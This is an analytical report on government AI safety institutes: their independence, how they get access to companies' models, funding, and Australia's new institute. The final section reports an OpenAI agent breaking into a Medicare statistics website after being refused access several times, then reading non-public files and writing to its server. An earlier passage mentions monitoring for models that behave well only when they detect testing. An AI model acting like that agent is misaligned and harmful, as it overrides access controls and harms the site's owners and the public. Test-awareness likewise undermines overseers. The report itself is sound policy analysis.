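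The centre still had no permanent director when the AP report came out, although in July the Commerce Department had expected to name one within weeks. The administration does not appear to have announced a director or a formal transfer of staff by early December. By then, news reports were covering a different body, the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump set up in October to coordinate federal work on AI. Its officials had met AI companies to discuss the voluntary safety accord signed in September, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci*, a 4 December report by the Czech news site iDNES.cz. The companies promised to have internal teams and outside auditors in place by the end of the year.

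### Closer to the White House

Critics of the new reporting line fear that political officials will alter or suppress the centre's findings, perhaps to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the AP that the hope was to have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such institutions. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, raised a different concern, arguing that treating model safety as a matter of national security provided a justification for secrecy and pushed aside privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. The Brennan Center had already argued in *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) that the administration's openness to outside interests undermined trust in its oversight of AI.

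Others expect the centre to gain prominence, and possibly money, from being near the president. This is plausible because it had so little influence where it was. Officials are more likely to use a test result if they see it before making a decision. Britain's institute also shows that testers can work close to a prime minister and still publish.

The influence the centre would gain depends on whom its staff report to. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described several officials competing to shape AI policy in June, and reported a clash between Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The Super Intelligence Force has since added more people to that competition. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other officials, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Neither Kratsios nor Cairncross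 is among them, so the centre's staff could move to the White House and still report to people outside the group the president has put in charge.

It is also uncertain whether the move will bring the centre more money. The administration had asked Congress for $28 million for the centre months before anyone reported the planned move, so the request is not evidence that the move helped.

The critics have the stronger case on publication, because Cairncross, reportedly one of the officials who stopped the centre's reviews, is also one of the two officials its senior staff would report to. The critics also claim that officials will alter results, but so far none of these reports describes a changed test score or conclusion. Supporters are probably right that the centre would be heard more often, but the public would have little way to check what it said.

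### Three kinds of independence

An institute that is independent of ministers can choose its work and keep its director when a minister dislikes a result. Independence from companies means it does not need their money or goodwill. Independence in scientific judgement means the testers decide which methods to use and what the results show, even if somebody else chose the question. A body can have one of these without the others. A company-funded laboratory could be free of ministers but reluctant to criticise its funder, while a government team could work on a subject chosen by a minister and still report its findings honestly.

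The table rates the seven forms of host on each kind of independence. A particular government may allow its institute more or less independence than the form requires.

| Form of host | From ministers | From companies | In scientific judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of a ministry (UK) | Low: ministers direct its work | High on money: the state pays | Medium: civil servants must be objective, but ministers can hold back results |
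| Standards agency (US) | Low to medium: senior officials can bypass the agency | Medium: public money, but close work with industry | High on methods, lower on publication |
| Public technology agency (Japan) | Medium: the minister sets goals for several years | Medium: the agency also supports the industry | Medium: specialist staff, but government priorities |
| Research institute (South Korea) | Medium: its own managers, but state funding | Medium: it may work with companies on technology | High on methods: researchers run the work |
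| University (Singapore) | Medium to high, until the grant needs renewing | Medium: universities often take company money | High: academics expect to publish |
| Steering group over agencies (France) | Low for the group, higher for some members | High on money: the members are public bodies | Medium to high: members can check one another |
| Network of institutions (India) | Low at the hub, higher for universities | Varies with each partner's funding | Medium to high: partners can disagree openly |

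An institute in any of these forms still depends on companies for access to unreleased models. Recruitment also ties it to them, since many of the best testers have worked for a developer or may want to later. Officials could reasonably have asked whether Burns should lead tests of his former employer's models, and they could have barred him from those tests. If he was removed altogether because the administration was in a dispute with Anthropic, that would have protected the centre from one company but made it less independent of politicians.

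An institute's distance from ministers on an organisation chart seems to matter less than one might expect. The American centre has NIST between it and the commerce secretary, but the White House reportedly intervened anyway. Britain's institute is closer to ministers, yet it has continued to publish tests such as those of Mythos Preview. The difference probably comes from how ministers have chosen to behave, which can change after an election.

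Transformer reports that H.R. 9363, the bill to put the American centre into law, calls for a study of moving it out of NIST, either to another part of the Commerce Department or into its own agency within the department. Some members of Congress have considered moving it to the departments of energy, state or war (the administration's name for the defence department). The Energy Department has national security expertise and supercomputers, so it could help with security clearances and computing. But like Commerce, it is under a cabinet secretary, so it would give the centre no more protection from the White House.

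The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a laboratory outside the civil service, set up as a federally funded research and development centre. Such centres work for a government agency over the long term but have much of the flexibility of a private body. The laboratory could more easily pay testers well, and its managers would not change with each administration. The Commerce Department would still sponsor the work and could restrict what the laboratory published unless the contract between them prevented it.

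Giving the American centre's director a fixed term, and allowing the government to dismiss them only for stated reasons, would protect the centre from ministers better than moving it elsewhere in government. Protecting scientific judgement requires a separate rule, such as a right for testers to publish their methods and main findings after a set period, with only genuine secrets removed.

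## How institutes get access to companies' models

Most institutes get only the access that developers agree to provide, though the EU's AI Office can demand models by law. Developers may offer early access to a chatbot, a version that answers dangerous questions, or details of how their safeguards work.

### What testers get to see

Anyone can test a public product. Testers enter prompts directly or through the paid interface that software developers use, and record the answers. This shows fairly well what ordinary users can do with a model, but refusals are hard to interpret. If a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the testers cannot tell whether it could. This matters a great deal because somebody may later find a jailbreak, a trick for getting past the safeguards.

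Testing an unreleased model gives the developer a chance to fix problems before the public can use it. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that a later review can still find faults, but too late for the developer to change the safeguards before launch. An early version may differ from the one the company releases, so testers also need to know which version they tested.

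Removing the safeguards lets testers separate what a model can do from how well the company controls it. If the unprotected version completes 60 of 100 harmful tasks and the protected version completes 3, the safeguards are blocking most of the harm the model could do, and a good jailbreak would be serious. If the unprotected version also completes only 3, the model is not much use to an attacker even without safeguards. Testers who had only the protected version would see a score of 3 in both cases.

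Some testers see more of a company's internal systems. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers access to its systems at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations and internal security information, according to eWeek. The researchers also worked with data from its classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. The AI Security Institute said it needed this kind of access, including tools and safeguard details that the companies keep private, for its work with Anthropic and OpenAI. Testers who know from the start how a classifier works can spend their limited time looking for ways around it, while an attacker might need months of trial and error to learn how it works.

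Developers can also let testers study how a model reaches its answers. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) describes joint research by the institute and Google DeepMind on monitoring chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Such monitoring could show, for example, that a model behaved well only because it had detected that it was being tested.

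The deepest access is to a model's weights, because anyone who has them can run, alter and inspect the model on their own computers. Most leading American developers guard their weights closely, but some companies publish theirs. The US centre needed no agreement to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, since anyone could download their weights, but it got this access only after the models were released.

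| What testers get | What they can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | What ordinary users can do with the model | Testing starts after release, and refusals can hide capabilities |
| Unreleased model, safeguards on | The same, while the developer can still make changes | The released version may differ |
| Model with safeguards reduced or removed | What it could do for someone who got past the safeguards | Testers also need the protected version to judge the safeguards |
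| Safeguard details and model reasoning | Why a safeguard fails, or how a model reached an answer | The developer chooses what to show |
| Weights | How the model works inside, and how it behaves after changes | Usually available only if the developer publishes them |

### From negotiation to publication

Access usually begins with a memorandum of understanding, a non-binding record of what two parties intend to do. The US AI Safety Institute signed its first two with developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* says each set up a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" before and after their public release. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described them as not legally binding. NIST's announcement is only a summary and does not define a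 major model, so a company could withhold a modest update without breaking any commitment described there.

The British memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI are public in full, but neither guarantees the institute access to any model. The science ministry (DSIT), which housed the institute at the time, signed both. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) says the company and the institute will continue their research on capabilities and security risks. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) says cooperation "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information.

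Google DeepMind went further in December 2025. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) offers the institute "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models and lasts 36 months. The memorandum does not define "priority", which could mean access before the public or merely before other outside testers.

An agreement between a company and an institute need not involve testing. Japan's institute signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic in October 2025. According to Japan AISI's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました。* (2025), the two will exchange information and good practice on how companies can evaluate models. That is useful to an institute learning how to run tests, but the announcement's summary of the memorandum does not mention access to any Anthropic model.

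| Agreement | What the published text or summary says about access | Duration given |
|---|---|---|
| US institute with Anthropic and OpenAI, August 2024 | Major new models, before and after release | None |
| UK with Anthropic, February 2025 | Continued joint research, with no mention of model access | None |
| UK with OpenAI, July 2025 | A possible programme for sharing technical information | None |
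| Japan's institute with Anthropic, October 2025 | Exchange of information on evaluation methods | None |
| UK with Google DeepMind, December 2025 | "Priority technical access" to frontier models | 36 months |
| US centre with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 | Evaluation before and after release | None |

Once a developer and an institute agree in principle, they have to settle confidentiality. The developer does not want rivals to learn its launch date or its model's weaknesses. The institute does not want the developer to see its test questions, because the developer could train its next model to pass them. Google DeepMind's British memorandum covers privacy law and personal data but neither of these problems. All three British memoranda say they do not affect binding agreements, so separate confidential contracts may cover the details, but the memoranda do not say whether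 such contracts exist.

The developer then has to give the testers access to the model. If it runs the model on its own servers, it may be able to see the testers' prompts, which is awkward when those prompts draw on secret knowledge about weapons. If the government runs the model, the developer has to trust officials with the weights. The American agreements of May 2026 allow testing in classified settings, but NIST did not explain in its announcement who runs the model there.

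Neither NIST's summaries nor the British memoranda give a minimum testing time. President Trump's June 2026 order sets a maximum of 30 days for the government to have a model, but under a separate voluntary scheme. A team with only a few days can run its existing automated tests but will struggle to build new ones, read long transcripts or try enough prompts and tools to get the model's best performance. A low score after a rushed test could therefore mean that the testers ran out of time.

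Testers normally tell the developer what they found. The American institute planned from the start to suggest safety improvements to Anthropic and OpenAI, working closely with its British counterpart, with which it had agreed in April 2024 to work. MeriTalk reported that the British institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that June and passed the results to the American institute. This let the Americans learn about the model two months before they had their own agreement with Anthropic. None of the published terms require a developer to fix what testers report.

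The published terms are weakest on the last step, publication. Google DeepMind's partnership with the British institute includes joint reports, which presumably give both sides a say in the wording. Neither the American summaries nor the British memoranda give testers a right to publish over a company's objection. They also don't specify how much notice an institute gets of a new model or what happens if a company changes its mind. Some of these terms may exist in unpublished documents, and others may depend on how well the staff on each side get on.

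Governments can change the terms too. The American centre renegotiated its earlier agreements to match the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan, and the agreements that NIST announced in May 2026 build on those. The 2024 announcement covered safety risks and ways to reduce them, while the 2026 announcement, in line with the centre's 2025 mandate, also covers a clear understanding in government of "the state of international AI competition".

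### What each side gains

A developer that gives an institute access to its models gets skilled testers who attack them and report what they find. OpenAI and Anthropic said in September 2025 that American and British government researchers had found previously undiscovered vulnerabilities and attack techniques, according to CyberScoop, and Anthropic changed some of its defences as a result. Government testers can also draw on secret knowledge about weapons.

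Testing by a national body may also be convenient for developers, because one federal tester is easier to deal with than fifty state ones. SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute* reported that in 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the American agreement and said it was important that testing happened "at the national level". He did not fully explain why.

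Access gives an institute early warning and lets its staff practise on the systems they are supposed to understand. The AI Security Institute says its work with developers is meant to inform governments about risks and help companies secure their systems. Those aims conflict when a finding is useful to the government but embarrassing to the company. The institute's partnership with Google DeepMind also extends beyond testing to the emotional effects of AI on users and simulations of how it might change jobs. The institute can therefore study some social effects despite its narrower remit, at least where a developer also wants to study them.

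Ministers want more than model access from these companies. The OpenAI memorandum discusses data centres and the use of AI in justice, defence and education. Google DeepMind's includes a version of its Gemini model based on England's national curriculum. Tech Policy Press' *UK Deepens Dependence on US Tech With New OpenAI Partnership* argued that the OpenAI deal would probably favour start-ups that use OpenAI's technology, but its main concern was the use of AI in areas like justice. A ministry that wants these things may be reluctant to complain if a company provides a model late or not at all. There is no direct evidence that this has happened, but putting investment and testing in one document makes it easier to trade one for the other.

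### When a company refuses or delays

An AI institute usually has no legal remedy when a company refuses its request for a model. It can wait for the public version, ask another institute what it knows, or tell the public that it did not get the model. A car company cannot keep its products away from safety testers like this. ABC News compares AI testing with the work of the US road safety agency, which crashes cars, shares the data with the public and sets national standards.

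In spring 2024, news reports said that several leading developers had not let the British institute test their models before release, although they had discussed such testing at Bletchley Park. Anthropic gave the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet that June, and Isaac and Larter say Google DeepMind has worked with it to test the company's most capable models since November 2023. By 2026, testing before release had become common, but companies could still opt out.

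Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the British institute's pre-release tests in September 2026, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* and Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The refusal was surprising because Anthropic had given the institute Mythos Preview in April. The company had not explained the decision when ITPro published *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that the institute was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's most powerful model the week before.

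American policy may be part of the explanation. The export control directive of June 2026 barred "any foreign national" from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Its wording would have covered British government testers. The directive came three days after Fable 5 launched, and Anthropic suspended access for all its customers because blocking only foreign nationals was too difficult. That experience might well make a company hesitate to send its next model to a foreign government. This is a guess, since Anthropic has not confirmed any reason. In TNW, Preston Byrne, a lawyer on the American side of the argument, instead blamed Britain's regulation of online speech, but his comment is an opinion about British policy, not evidence of Anthropic's reasons.

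According to eWeek, only selected American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at the time, through what the company calls trusted-access programmes. Waiting for the public version would therefore not have helped much. Developers are most likely to restrict their most dangerous models, so an institute without early access may also be unable to test them as a customer. Semafor reported fears in the UK that the US government alone would review frontier models, and separate concerns about an AI security framework that the White House has not published.

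One critic wrote on X that an institute relying on models that companies volunteer "has no teeth", and called for compulsory testing. TNW replied that withholding one model may be a one-off decision rather than a policy, since the institute had just tested GPT-6 Astra. It suggested watching whether the institute received Anthropic's next frontier model before release, and whether OpenAI followed Anthropic's example. This seems the right test because, although the critic is correct about the institute's legal position, a single refusal is weak evidence that the system has stopped working.

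Anthropic does not seem to object to outside testers in general. On the day Semafor reported the refusal, the company promised "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI. A developer that can choose its testers may choose one with a better technical team, or one whose findings cause less political trouble, and the public would find it hard to tell which it had done.

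Giving an institute late access to a model can be almost as damaging as refusing access. If a company provides a model two days before launch, it can truthfully say that a government institute tested the model, even though the institute learned very little. Publishing the dates of each test would show when this happens.

When an institute lacks access to a model, other institutes' results can partly make up for it, as Britain's did for the Americans in June 2024. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) describes an agreement with Britain, announced in May, to share information on new AI capabilities and how to test them. This could help Australia's new institute a good deal, but a partner can share only what its own agreements with developers allow, and only about models it has received.

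### New York's centre without special access

On 10 November 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, a state centre at Binghamton University that will test AI systems. According to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*, its researchers will examine whether systems are secure, whether people can manipulate them, and whether they produce dangerous results or compromise privacy. Greg Morrisett, one of its two interim directors, also wants to work on stopping AI agents from escaping closed test environments. Both kinds of work would suit a national institute.

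But Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that the centre can study only what AI companies disclose publicly. It has no special right to unreleased models, versions without safeguards or internal records. It could still do valuable work, because university researchers can test public products, repeat companies' published experiments and examine any model whose weights are available. They also have less reason to worry about offending a developer, because they have no early access to lose.

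ABC Color's *Nueva York crea el primer centro estatal de EE.UU* (2026) reports that the centre will bring together 80 experts and use the computers of Empire AI, a university consortium backed by about $340 million of public money and $160 million of private investment. That $500 million is not the centre's own budget. According to SUNY (2026), the state had already announced the centre in January, with $30 million from donors and $25 million of state money. The November launch gave it a more prominent role in testing.

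A separate law, New York's RAISE Act, will give the centre more to study. From 1 January 2027, large developers must publish information about their safety practices and tell the state about safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. If a company fails to report or makes false statements, the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. The law does not give the centre enforcement powers or access to unreleased models. CBS News described the centre as a way "to police tech companies", which overstates what it can do.

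### Company credits for the AI Biosecurity Lab

The British government accepted a different kind of help from developers in October 2026, when it announced the AI Biosecurity Lab. The lab is separate from the AI Security Institute and will mainly use AI models, whereas the institute tests them. *Great Britain*, the St Kitts Nevis Observer's reprint of the government's text, says the lab will be an independent non-profit with £100 million of public money. Its early work will be to detect biological threats sooner and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments.

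OpenAI and Anthropic offered up to £200 million in model credits to the wider biosecurity initiative, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. Credits let an organisation use a company's models free up to a set value. The government's text links the whole sum to the lab's launch. It says OpenAI promised £100 million in credits and computing, with trusted access to its most capable relevant models, and Anthropic promised "up to" £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab* omits "up to" from Anthropic's contribution, which makes the offer sound firmer than it is.

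The credits are worth less to the lab than the same amount of cash, since it cannot use them to pay a biologist or spend OpenAI's credits on a rival's model. They probably also cost the companies less than £200 million, because a company normally values credits at the price it charges customers. In return, the companies get scientists who learn to work with their models and may keep using them when the credits run out.

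This help does not pay for the AI Security Institute's tests, so the credits do not show that developers fund their own examiners. The government's extra £120 million for the institute is separate public money. But the credits do give ministers another reason to stay on good terms with two companies whose models the institute tests. This concern would become more serious if the lab started assessing those models itself. Eastern Eye noted at the time that further details of the lab's remit had yet to emerge.

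### How dependent are the institutes?

Critics say institutes depend too much on companies because access is voluntary and staff move between the two. Mythos 5.1 showed that a developer can withhold a model from even a well-funded institute with a good record. A subtler risk is that testers soften a report to protect future access. Outsiders could rarely detect this, so the lack of known cases is only slightly reassuring.

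People do move between government and AI companies. Matt Clifford, who was the prime minister's AI adviser until June 2025, now leads Anthropic's international affairs. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) quotes him praising the government for opening the lab. He is not known to have worked on the institute's tests, so his move is better evidence of ties between ministers and companies than of anything about the evaluations. An institute that refused to hire anyone from a developer would be more independent but worse at its job.

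Defenders can cite the vulnerabilities that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2025, which show that government testers do find faults in their partners' products. But the companies announced those findings themselves and described how cooperation had improved their safeguards. A report that a company wanted to stop would be a better test of the institutes' independence. The British evaluation of Mythos Preview was frank about what the model could do in a cyber-attack, but it hardly contradicted Anthropic, which had already called the model too powerful for general release.

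Conflict-of-interest rules are a weaker safeguard so far. Google DeepMind's memorandum says neither side intends to do anything that would create an organisational conflict in future government purchasing. That would help if the ministry were choosing between Google and a competitor. The memorandum does not say whether a former employee may test the company's models, or whether someone may test them while negotiating for a job there. The general rules for civil servants cover some of this, but an institute could do more by publishing its own rules on shareholdings, previous employers and waiting periods.

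The best argument for voluntary agreements is that they gave testers access that no British or American law had secured. Without them, the British institute would have had to wait for models to go on sale, and the American centre could not have tested the unreleased models included in its more than 40 evaluations. Both governments would have known less if they had refused such access on principle. This is a good reason to start with voluntary agreements, but it does little to justify relying on them indefinitely.

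Institutes could reduce the problem without waiting for a law by publishing, for each major model, whether they asked for access, when they received it, how long they had, and whether the safeguards were on. This would not reveal a company's secrets. A developer could still refuse access, but the public would know, and readers could tell a thorough test from a rushed one.

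## What the public could know about Australia's institute, date by date

On 25 November 2025 the Australian government announced an AI safety institute without saying what it would cost, how many people would work there or whether it would have any legal powers. Ministers answered some of these questions within weeks, but other answers came out only because people requested internal papers under Australia's freedom of information (FOI) law. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which hosts the institute, released two sets of papers in 2026, so readers can now compare what ministers said in public with what officials told ministers at the time.

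The comparison is limited because the department removed many passages before release. It marked each gap with the section of the law it relied on, such as the one protecting Cabinet business or the one protecting internal advice, but these marks don't reveal what the passages said.

### An announcement ahead of the plan

Tim Ayres, the industry minister, and Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, announced the institute 18 months after Australia committed to creating one at the Seoul summit. In *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* (2025), they promised that it would evaluate new AI capabilities, advise on where laws needed updating, coordinate action across government and publish research.

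Journalists immediately asked how much funding the institute would get. Ayres (2025), in *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute*, replied that he left the figures to the treasurer and the finance minister, who would publish them in the mid-year budget update a few weeks later. He expected the institute to be running early in 2026. On the radio, Sabra Lane asked him how much it would cost, how many people it would employ and where it would be based. Ayres (2025), in *Interview with Sabra Lane, ABC AM*, answered only the last question, saying it would be in his department in Canberra.

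Officials had finished a briefing for ministers the day before the announcement. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2025) includes this briefing and an outline plan for setting up the institute. Officials still had to define the institute's scope, objectives and performance measures, confirm its budget, resources, roles and responsibilities, and recruit a senior executive. That week they also planned to create the project board that would oversee this work. In the briefing, officials asked ministers to note the department's approach by 8 December, nearly two weeks after the announcement.

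The list includes "Confirm budget", but the government published a figure only a week later. Ministers had probably settled the total, or something close to it, while officials still had to work out what to spend it on. The officials also told ministers that they were well advanced in planning the institute's structure, computer systems and recruitment, and that some of its work was already in place, including the basics of monitoring AI risks and harms and cooperation with other countries. But the government itself had not yet settled several of the details that journalists wanted.

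Other events partly explain the timing. According to the briefing, the announcement would fall in Australia's AI Week and coincide with an industry event at the National Press Club. Ayres told Lane that he wanted to use the week to describe what the institute would do. The government also planned to publish its National AI Plan, with the institute as a central part, on 2 December. Officials' tasks for the week included "holding lines", which are prepared answers to questions that a minister cannot yet answer in full, so the department seems to have expected questions about the missing details.

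Information Age quoted an outside expert, Michael Noetel of the University of Queensland, who called the institute "an excellent move" but said the choice of leader would be one of the most important things to get right. He wanted somebody credible in Silicon Valley who could negotiate with companies for access. His colleague Alexander Saeri asked for a mission centred on the risks of frontier AI and for money for computing.

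### A$29.8 million or A$29.9 million

The first funding figure appeared on 2 December, when Ayres and Charlton's *National AI Plan* announced A$29.9 million (roughly US$20 million) to establish the institute. They did not say how many years the money would cover, so someone who read only that announcement could have taken it for a single year's budget.

Later that month, the Australian Government's mid-year budget update, the *Mid-Year Economic and Fiscal Outlook 2025–26*, supplied the missing period. It divides the money by financial year, which runs from July to June.

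| Financial year | Funding for the institute |
|---|---|
| 2025–26 | A$3.6 million |
| 2026–27 | A$10.5 million |
| 2027–28 | A$7.8 million |
| 2028–29 | A$8.0 million |
| Each year from 2029–30 | A$7.9 million |

The first four figures add up to A$29.9 million, but the text below them gives the total as A$29.8 million. Rounding probably explains the difference. For example, spending of A$3.57 million, A$10.47 million, A$7.77 million and A$7.98 million would round to the figures in the table but add up to A$29.79 million. According to the budget document, its measures may not add up because of rounding. The total in the December announcement may be the sum of the rounded figures, or the total may have changed slightly before the budget update. Either way, A$29.8 million is the better figure. It also appears in the department's internal paper of February 2026 and in the Department of Industry,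 Science and Resources' *Table Request from Canavan to Secretary DISR*, which lists the year's new measures for a Senate committee.

The average is A$7.45 million a year, but the amount varies from year to year. The first year's money had to last only about seven months from the announcement. The second year's is about 40% above the average, perhaps because setting up testing systems is expensive. The budget then falls by about a quarter in July 2027. The A$7.9 million a year after that has no end date, which should make it easier to offer permanent jobs, although a later government could still cut the money.

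The internal paper says only "a further $7.9 million ongoing from 2029-30", without "per year", so a reader without the budget update might have thought this was a single payment. iTnews' *Gov backs its own AI adoption with $225m* made a bigger mistake, reporting almost A$30 million a year for four years, or about A$120 million in total, which is four times the real figure. The same budget update gave A$225.2 million over four years to the government's own use of AI, about seven and a half times what it gave the institute.

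The size of the budget soon became a political issue. Dudley-Nicholson reported in *AI on a budget* that a Senate committee had heard the institute would have a fraction of the funding of similar bodies overseas. Ayres defended the institute, saying it would have features comparable to those of the overseas bodies and could deal with the risks.

### A branch without powers

By February 2026 officials had a much clearer description of the institute. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources described it in a paper for Charlton as a branch of the department's Technology and Digital Policy Division, with three functions and four teams. The head of the responsible division cleared the paper on 2 February.

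The institute's first function is to monitor and analyse new AI capabilities, risks and effects, partly by testing advanced systems. It also shares what it learns with agencies and regulators, and tracks whether they act on the risks it identifies. Its remaining function is to work with experts and other governments on developing, using and governing AI safely. That includes advising the National AI Centre, another government body, which turns the advice into guidance for businesses and the public.

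Only one of the four teams, Technical AI Safety Evaluation, has testing as its main job. The Emerging AI Risks team looks for new dangers and for harms that are already happening. AI Risk Advisory advises agencies and deals with outside experts and the intelligence services. AI Regulatory Engagement handles requests from regulators and tracks their responses to known risks. Judging by these roles, the institute is at least as much a coordinating and advisory unit as a laboratory. If each employee costs an assumed A$250,000 a year including overheads, the A$7.8 million for 2027–28 would pay for about 31 people, or about eight per team, with nothing left for computing.

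According to the paper, the institute was "not a compliance or enforcement body", had no statutory powers and would not offer a public advisory service.

The announcement in November had given a different impression. Ayres and Charlton wrote that the government would make sure the institute had the "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law". Several news outlets took this to mean that the institute would enforce the law. Dudley-Nicholson (2025) wrote in *National AI safety hub to manage risks, deliver rewards* that a single organisation would coordinate AI rules and ensure that businesses did not break them. Pollock (2025) put the claim in his headline, *AI Safety Institute to ensure AI company compliance*, and quoted Joseph Mitchell of the Australian Council of Trade Unions, who welcomed the government's commitment to an institute with the capability to hold developers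 accountable.

These were fair readings of a badly worded sentence, because most people would assume that a body with the capability to ensure compliance would do so. A very careful reader might have noticed that a capability is not a legal power, and that ministers had not mentioned a law to create one.

The government had softened the wording by 2 December. *Keep Australians safe*, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' chapter on safety in the National AI Plan, said the institute would support existing regulators with independent advice, and those regulators would make companies comply. Agencies and regulators would also remain responsible for dealing with harms in their own fields. Anyone who read the chapter could correct the press reports within a week, although it did not state outright that the institute had no powers.

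The objective in the outline plan from the week of the announcement did not mention enforcement either. It described a capability for "monitoring, testing, and facilitating information sharing". The public promise was stronger than the department's working description. Loose drafting would have had the same result, so the difference does not show that ministers meant to mislead anyone. The promise still left unions and businesses with the wrong idea of what the institute would do.

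In November ministers said the institute would publish research to inform industry, academia and "the Australian people". The December plan mentioned only industry and academia, and by February the National AI Centre was to be the main channel to the public. The change may have little practical effect, because anyone can still read the institute's published research. But most Australians would probably hear about its findings from the centre, in a version written for businesses and consumers.

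The institute's remit is still broad. It covers what the December plan calls upstream risks, which come from what models can do and how companies build them, and downstream harms, which people suffer when somebody uses an AI system. The institute can study discrimination and online abuse as well as cyber-attacks, whereas its British counterpart moved away from bias in 2025. Saeri had wanted a sharper focus on frontier models, and he had good reason to worry that the institute would try to cover too much with such a small budget.

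### What was running by April 2026

In November 2025 the department told ministers that its in-house capability to test frontier AI would be operational by 30 April 2026. The February paper gave a looser target of "operational capability" from April, which does not mention frontier testing and makes April a starting point instead of a deadline. The public had only the minister's phrase "early in 2026".

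The February paper also had a section on progress towards opening the institute, but the department removed its contents before release, so the section doesn't show whether the work was on schedule. The department would have had to describe its security arrangements and staffing there even if everything was going well, so the removal is not evidence of a delay.

Australia's AI Safety Institute was operating in some form by June. According to its *About us* web page that month, it had in-house technical specialists and worked with the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, and CSIRO, the national science agency. It also had memorandums of understanding with frontier AI companies, but the page did not name the companies or describe the access they had agreed to give.

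The evidence that the institute was testing models on its own is weaker. Testing new models was one of its three stated goals, but the page did not describe a completed in-house test of a frontier model. It listed joint tests with other countries, to which "Australia" had contributed with help from Australian researchers. Some of that work could be older than the institute, because the international network ran its first joint test in 2024. Parts of the page were still in the future tense, such as the statements that the institute "will provide" technical information to regulators and "will gain" insights into how AI affects families and businesses.

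On 30 April, the department's target date for frontier testing, the independent MP Kate Chaney called the institute underfunded in a Pearls and Irritations article, *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*. She wrote that Britain's institute received 16 times as much money and had been able to test Anthropic's Mythos model, while Australia had not been given the chance. She doubted that an underfunded institute could have contributed much to the testing anyway.

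Chaney's article is good evidence that Australia lacked access to one important model. It does not show that the testing team was unprepared, because a team can have working equipment and no unreleased model to test. She also argued that Britain gets early access because of its larger budget. Money probably helps, but Anthropic later withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British institute.

The institute therefore opened roughly when its minister had promised. The public still does not know whether it met the more demanding internal target for frontier testing.

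### The Office of AI

On 15 July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced another body, the Office of AI, in his own department. According to The Citizen's *Australia to create Office of AI to shape national artificial intelligence rules* (2026), the office would coordinate the country's response to AI's opportunities and challenges. It would manage the development of national AI standards, including rules on where companies could build large data centres and how much power and water they could use. Albanese said the government would introduce legislation early in 2027, according to The Standard's *Australia to establish government AI office, curb data centres' water use*.

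Some of this work overlaps with the institute's. Ministers had said in November that the institute would coordinate action on AI, and the February paper gave it the lead in coordinating departments' work on AI safety. Eight months after the institute's announcement, Albanese was still describing the government's response as "issue-by-issue, sector by sector". Chen reported in *Australia to establish government AI office to coordinate regulation* that Albanese compared the new approach with earlier ones for civil aviation and genetics.

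The new office has a much wider remit, covering investment and energy as well as safety. Because it sits in the prime minister's department, it should be able to settle disagreements between ministries more easily than a branch of the industry department could. The sensible division is for the office to develop the rules and the institute to provide the technical evidence. The government has not published details of how the two will work together, so some duplication is likely.

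### The Medicare breach and the planned regulator

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent found a way in after the site had refused it access several times, according to cash.ch's *Australien nimmt KI-Entwickler stärker in die Pflicht*. It could then read non-public files and write data to the internal server. It does not appear to have taken personal information.

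The Australian government did not hear from OpenAI about the incident until September. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reported that the company sent its message to a general email inbox that staff checked only once a day. OpenAI apologised for the breach and its slow response. It is unclear whether the agent's actions broke any Australian law, according to Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*.

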